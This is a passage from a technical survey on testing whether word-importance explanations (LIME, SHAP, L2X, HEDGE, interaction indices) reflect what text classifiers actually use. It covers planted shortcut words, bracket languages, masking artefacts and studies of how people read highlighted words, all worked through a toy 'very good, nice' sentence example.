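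An explanation method fails outright if it ranks an ignored word first. It makes a milder error if it ranks an ignored word above one that clearly matters. Each cell gives the percentage of reviews with an outright failure, then the percentage with at least one milder error.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.24, 24.39 | 14.79, 32.08 | 2.92, 13.93 |
| SHAP | 4.74, 16.81 | 4.24, 13.53 | 2.65, 9.20 |
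| L2X | 6.58, 28.85 | 12.95, 31.61 | 12.77, 29.83 |

L2X did worst on most of these measures, although it is the only one of the three designed to find a set of words. The number of words it chooses has to be set in advance, and Camburu and colleagues used the average number that people had highlighted, between 13 and 23, although the networks often relied heavily on only one or two.

In one review, "gorgeous" was the only word that clearly mattered for the palate rating. LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" as the top two words, although the network did not use either. A person checking the explanation might well have approved of "mouthfeel", since it describes how a beer feels on the palate.

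Some of the misrankings may describe the model correctly. Suppose a network of this kind selected "very" and "good" from the movie sentence and gave the same scores as the four rules. It would pass both filters, but exact Shapley values would still rank "nice" above "very", which would count as an error in the test. Camburu and colleagues say their test is for the set explanation and isn't aimed directly at LIME or SHAP. Ranking an ignored word first is harder to justify, but even that can happen if removing other words would make the network select it.

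### Planted word pairs

Another way to know part of the answer is to plant a rule in the training data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, invented words that appeared nowhere in their data and made them reliable signs of the correct label. They used film reviews and comments labelled as toxic or not, and planted three kinds of rule:

- A single word determines the label.
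- A word determines the label only if a certain other word is also present.
- Two words determine the label by the order in which they appear.

The rule that needs both planted words is more strictly joint than "very good" in the four-rule model, because neither planted word is informative alone, whereas "good" scores 0.6 without "very". The researchers also put one word of a pair into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the network would not treat the invented words as a sign of artificial text.

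They then tested whether the network used the rule. It scored at least 99.7% on new texts whose labels followed the rule, while a network trained only on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. This evidence is more secure than the usual kind because it comes from complete texts, with nothing removed. Sarpong and Commey value the protocol because it establishes what the model relies on, which people's markings can't do.

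A good explanation should rank the planted words highest. Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even with simple rules, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well on the language model BERT. The results also depended on small choices, such as whether to explain the probability or the logit. In an ordinary film review, the importance of the word "eastwood" ranged from highest to lowest, depending on the method.

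When a planted pair indicates a favourable label in a review that is already favourable, the review's own words can still support the prediction after the pair is removed, as "nice" does in the movie sentence. This could have complicated the test, so the researchers also tried texts in which the planted words reversed the original label and the rest of the review could not support the prediction. The results were very similar.

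The experiment proves that networks can learn joint rules, but not that they usually do. One natural example comes from earlier findings, cited by Bastings and colleagues, that BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of a film review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Neither "3" alone nor the same words scattered through the text would indicate much about the review's sentiment.

A method should also report no interactions when there are none. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests this with a benchmark of real answers from three language models, grouped by persona attributes such as gender identity and orientation. In one version of the data, the attributes have separate effects but no interactions, so every interaction a method reports is a false alarm. Other versions contain planted interactions of known size. Planting them in the answers avoids a problem that Oh points out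 with trained models, which can develop interactions that were not in the rule used to generate their data.

### Brackets and grammar

Formal languages allow a similar test for whole systems of rules. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to tell valid strings of symbols from slightly altered ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy, strong evidence that they had learned the rules.

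In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, so only those two symbols should interact. A method scores 1 if it always ranked their interaction highest, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

| Method | Blank symbol (all zeros) | Symbols from valid strings | Symbols from invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
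| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The columns differ in what replaces a removed symbol. No method was reliable when the replacement was a blank, which never appeared in the networks' training data. When the replacements were symbols from other strings, the two Shapley-based indices were perfect, but the other methods' results depended on which strings were used.

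An example shows why valid strings work well. Suppose there are three equally common symbols, and a valid string scores 1 and an invalid one 0. Replacing both of the first two symbols with a matching pair from another valid string leaves the score at 1. Replacing only one of them leaves a match a third of the time, so the average score is 1/3. The interaction is then 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1, or about 1.33. No other pair of positions would interact, because only the first two symbols affect validity.

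For a language of nested round and square brackets, replacing removed brackets with a blank again worked poorly. The two Shapley-based indices scored 0.56 and 0.58 with the blank, but at least 0.999 when each removed bracket was replaced with its counterpart of the other type, such as "(" with "[". English words have no such obvious counterparts.

Jumelet and Zuidema then studied English with RoBERTa, a larger language model they had trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically, as "very" depends on "good". The best combination of method and replacement scored 0.757. The Shapley-based indices did best with an all-zero replacement, which had worked badly for brackets.

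So a method that passes a test on brackets may not be the right one for English. Or RoBERTa may rely less on grammar than Jumelet and Zuidema expected, in which case a low score would be correct. They call the general difficulty the attribution generalisation problem and leave it unsolved.

### Unnatural inputs after removal

Most of the evidence from trained models is open to doubt because an interaction is calculated partly from the network's scores for sentences with words blanked out. The network learned from complete sentences, so its scores for incomplete ones may be almost arbitrary.

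*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* describes an extreme case in which someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by masking the word. Every explanation compares the word's score with the score for a mask, which never appeared in the training data. The mask's score depends on the network's random starting point and other settings, not on anything the network learned about sentiment.

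The movie sentence shows how this could distort an interaction. Suppose the model returned 0.2 for the text with all three words masked, and its other scores stayed the same, including the 0.9 for the complete sentence. The interaction between "very" and "good" without "nice" would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, and the one between "good" and "nice" without "very" would shrink from −0.6 to −0.4. If the model returned 0.6 for the masked text instead, the second interaction would be zero, and "good" and "nice" would no longer look redundant.

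Such measurements accurately describe how the network scores masked text, and the paper doesn't dispute this. It objects that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, while an explanation based on these scores partly reflects chance. Similarly, SPEX could be right about how a classifier treats a review with half its words blanked out and still reveal little about how it treats ordinary reviews.

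To see how much the choice of replacement matters, the researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two datasets, film reviews and sentence pairs. They chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, removed them in five different ways, and measured the loss of accuracy. All five methods removed the same words, so any difference between them had to come from the replacement.

The two best methods were replacing a word with the mask symbol and making the network's attention skip it. Replacing words with zeros could lower accuracy by over 10 percentage points more than using the mask symbol, and deleting words could lower it by nearly 5 points more than skipping them. Averaging over plausible substitute words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. But substitutes can add new evidence, so lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the resulting texts are less like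 those the network was trained on.

The proposed remedy is *counterfactual training*. The network also trains on a copy of each text that keeps the original label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random, so it learns to handle incomplete text. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the replacement methods almost disappeared.

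Explanations scored worse on the usual tests after counterfactual training. With ordinary training, a random search could find small sets of words that fully preserved the network's confidence on the sentence-pair dataset. With counterfactual training, the best sets it found lowered confidence by about 15 points. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, removing the chosen words lowered confidence by 56 points with ordinary training and by 32 with counterfactual training. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a network's confidence to an extreme. Some of the small sufficient sets found in ordinary networks may therefore exist only because masked text is unfamiliar to those networks.

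The remedy can't guarantee that the random starting point no longer affects the explanation, and it produces a new network, so it doesn't help someone who needs to explain a model already in use. It might also make words more interchangeable than ordinary training would, because every shortened copy keeps the label of the full text and the network learns to reach the same answer from whichever words are left. The experiments did not test this.

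## What readers learn from a ranked list, a set or a phrase

An explanation can be correct about the model and still mislead the person who reads it. One test is to ask readers to use the explanation to predict the model's output when words are removed. For the movie sentence, three useful changes are removing "nice", removing "very", and removing both "good" and "nice".

The table compares five ways of showing why the sentence scored 0.9. A phrase tree scores phrases as well as words. An interaction graph scores each word and labels the links between words with their interactions. The answers are the best a careful reader could work out, given that adding a word never lowers the score and that {"very", "good"} is the only minimal sufficient set.

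| Form | Without "nice" | Without "very" | Without "good" and "nice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ranked words with Shapley values | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Sufficient set | 0.9 | below 0.9 | below 0.9 |
| Set and Shapley values together | 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Phrase tree | 0.9 | not shown | 0 |
| Interaction graph | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |

The answers for the ranked list come from subtracting a word's value from 0.9. People do seem to read such numbers this way. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud while using explanations made of weights, and some added up the contributions, usually only roughly. For the movie sentence, subtraction works fairly well for two of the questions but fails badly for "nice", where it predicts a fall of 0.37 and the score doesn't change. As with the simpler sentence earlier, the list doesn't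 show whether the model just adds the values.

The set gives readers the right answer about "nice". On the other two questions, they learn only that the score falls. Without "very", "nice" keeps the score at 0.7, but readers could easily assume that nothing is left to support a favourable score.

### Showing the set and the scores together

Camburu and colleagues suggest giving readers both explanations, which also helps with the beer review that criticises only the taste. The set contains only "amazing appearance", so a reader who also sees a negative Shapley value for "bad" can infer that something else in the review offsets the bad taste.

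For the movie sentence, the combination shows that "nice" isn't needed for the 0.9 but matters in some shorter version of the sentence. It also narrows down the other answers, though only with some algebra. The Shapley values of "nice" and "very" differ by 0.25. With three words, that difference is half the sum of two gaps: "nice" alone minus "very" alone, and "good" with "nice" minus "very good". The set tells us that "very good" scores 0.9, so:

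"nice" alone + "good" with "nice" − "very" alone = 1.4

"Good" with "nice" scores at least as much as "nice" alone, so at least 0.7. It can't score more than 0.8, or it would count as a second sufficient set. Removing "very" therefore leaves a score between 0.7 and 0.8. Similar reasoning puts the score of "very" alone between 0 and 0.2.

The sufficient set and the Shapley values together don't determine the exact score after a word is removed. Suppose another model gave 0.4 for "good", 0.6 for "nice", 0.8 for both, 0.9 for "very good", and nothing extra for "very" with "nice". It would have the same sufficient set and the same three Shapley values, but removing "very" would leave 0.8 instead of 0.7. Camburu suggests in the thesis that the two explanations together may give a complete picture of a model's decision. Here they come close, but few readers would do the algebra, and a tool could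 show the scores directly.

If an interaction graph shows dividends, the reader can find scores by adding them. The score without "very" is 0.6 for "good" plus 0.7 for "nice", minus 0.6 for the link between them, which gives 0.7. Only the full sentence's score comes out wrong, at 1.0 instead of 0.9, because the remaining −0.1 belongs to all three words and a link joins only two. If the graph instead showed Shapley values at the words and the Shapley interaction index on the links, addition would also give the wrong score without "nice", 0.78. A graph of ten words could need 45 links.

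### Trees of phrases

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) describes HEDGE, a method that builds a tree from the top down. It starts with the whole text, splits it where the two sides interact least, and repeats until only single words are left. Each piece gets a score for how strongly the model favours its original prediction when given only that piece. In the paper's example, "a waste of good performance", the most important piece is "waste of good", which shows the reader that "good" did not count as praise.

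On the movie sentence, a cut anywhere between "nice" and "very good" gives an interaction of 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.7, while a cut between "very" and "good" gives 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.6 = −0.4. HEDGE takes the lowest value, so it separates "nice" from "very good" first and splits "very good" last. The tree shows 0.7 for "nice" and 0.9 for "very good", then 0 for "very" and 0.6 for "good". Most people would probably draw the same tree by hand, but HEDGE only produces it because it treats a negative interaction as weak. If HEDGE ignored the signs, its first cut would fall between "very" and "good", leaving "very" in the same piece as "nice".

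The tree doesn't contain the pair "good" and "nice", because they are not next to each other. A reader who wants to know the score without "very" has to guess whether to add 0.6 and 0.7 or use the higher one.

Nine crowdworkers evaluated HEDGE on 100 film reviews. They saw each review and the top-scoring word or phrase from each method, and guessed whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 56% with KernelSHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values.

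This is weak evidence for trees, because the crowdworkers never saw one. Chen and colleagues showed them only the top feature, limited to five words. The model was also right about 87% of the reviews, so someone who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would have done almost as well as the HEDGE group. A test like this also couldn't separate the two explanations of the 0.9, since anyone shown either "very good" or "nice" would guess "positive".

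In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) drop the requirement that grouped words be adjacent. Their method builds groups from the bottom up, measuring how much removing one group changes the importance of another and merging the two with the largest effect. In one review, it joins "courage" to "is inspiring" across the words in between. Since such groups don't form an ordinary tree, each row of the display shows only the newest group and its score.

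If importance is measured by leave-one-out effects, this method would merge "good" with "nice" first. Removing either word changes the other's effect by 0.7, a total of 1.4, compared with 0.4 for "very" and "good". The phrase "very good" would never appear, so a reader wouldn't learn that it is enough. The reader could still answer all three questions correctly, because the bottom row would give the exact drops in the score for "nice" (0) and "very" (0.2), and the next row would give the drop for "good" and "nice" together (0.9).

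In automatic tests on two datasets, deleting or masking the words the method ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by an average of 63.6 points, compared with 52.5 for ordinary leave-one-out and 54.7 for HEDGE. Ju and colleagues did not test the display on people, because they thought a reliable test would have to be very large.

People may also connect words differently than the methods do. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared explanations made of linked phrases with human annotations on pairs of sentences. The best agreement was 78% for individual words but 57% for the links between them.

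### How people read highlighted words

Most tools show word scores by colouring the text, with a stronger colour for a higher score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people understand what the colours show. They gave 50 crowdworkers 150 short English reviews each, with words in shades of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words was to the model. The scores behind the colours were random, so any pattern in the ratings that was unrelated to colour had to come from the readers.

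Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should, but other things also shifted the ratings:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with strong sentiment, good or bad, got higher ratings.
- Ratings crept up as participants worked through the 150 sentences.

The sentiment effect suggests that people partly answered a different question, namely which words they would have used themselves. A study of 25 German speakers, who were told that the model checked facts, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and practice. A third study replaced the random scores with scores calculated from a real sentiment model. Its 60 participants also showed the word-length effect, but not the effects of sentence length or sentiment.

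"Very", "good" and "nice" all have four letters, so word length shouldn't affect how readers compare them, but sentiment might. "Very" has little sentiment of its own, so readers would probably rate it as less important than its colour indicates. That would widen the gap between "nice" and "very", which already conflicts with the set explanation.

Bar charts removed the word-length effect in the third study, presumably because every word's bar gets the same space, but they didn't remove most of the other effects. One participant raised a problem that changing the colours wouldn't fix. The word "it" in "took care of it" was bright red. The participant objected that "it" means nothing outside the phrase, but concluded that the model must be scoring the word alone because the spaces between the words weren't coloured. Someone who sees "very" and "good" in separate coloured boxes could also conclude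 that the model scores each word alone, although the four-rule model gives "very" alone a score of 0.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of influence directly in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, for example whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems. They recruited 100 crowdworkers to rate the importance of words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. Of these, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw scores from SHAP.

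With random scores, readers saw a word's importance as closer to the score of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase and the first of these was coloured with medium strength. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a word seemed more important next to an unrelated pale one. Within a phrase, the word on the right had no clear effect with random scores, but with SHAP scores it made the importance of weakly coloured words seem closer to its own score. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the results differ because SHAP scores within a sentence depend on one another.

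Suppose a tool coloured the movie sentence by its Shapley values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Based on the random-score results, we would expect "good" to look less important than it is, because of the pale "very" to its left, and "nice" to look more important than it is, because the words around it have no colour. The two values are only 0.05 apart, so readers might well rank "nice" first. Based on the SHAP results, we would expect "very" to look more important because it is next to "good".

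These are extrapolations from small effects. A word's own colour mattered far more than its neighbours' colours, and two of the three significant neighbour effects in the random-score experiment only just passed the usual threshold, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.049. Jacovi and colleagues present their results as proof that neighbouring colours have an influence, not as a measure of how strong it would be elsewhere. But they question whether tools should keep showing importance word by word, and that doubt seems justified for "very good".

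### Scores compared with rules

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly compare a ranked list, a sufficient set and a display of interactions on text. The closest studies compare scores with rules on tabular data.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 438 people a model's decisions to approve or reject loans. Each person saw one of six displays. One display, Anchors, gives a rule whose conditions are enough to produce the same prediction consistently, so it is similar to a sufficient set. Anchors had the lowest average comprehension score, 23.0, compared with 41.2 for LIME and 39.7 for a SHAP chart.

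The questions favoured scores, though. Two of the three were about which feature had the most predictive power and which ones pushed the model towards its decision, which a display of scores lists but a rule doesn't. Readers never had to say what would happen if a feature changed. Their own estimates of how well they understood were only weakly correlated with their results (0.33), so those estimates wouldn't have been a good substitute for a test.

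In the main study by Rawshan and colleagues, 340 participants saw weights, a decision tree or both, and either predicted the model's answer or changed one attribute to get a different answer. Changing the answer was harder than predicting it. Weights helped most for judging wine, where the attributes had roughly additive effects, and rules helped most for classifying mushrooms, where they didn't. If that carries over to text, rules should suit the four-rule model better than scores do. However, the study's explanations described the whole model, not a single prediction.

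*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which larger explanations made readers slower and less satisfied. Showing readers both the set and the Shapley values might have the same effect, especially since the two appear to conflict on "nice".

Some readers would rather have a written explanation. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, the vast majority of participants disliked highlighted words, mainly because nothing connected the words to the model's reasoning. Several suggested combining a written explanation with a few highlights. For the movie sentence, a short written explanation could be that "very good" gives 0.9 and that "nice" would still give 0.7 without that phrase.
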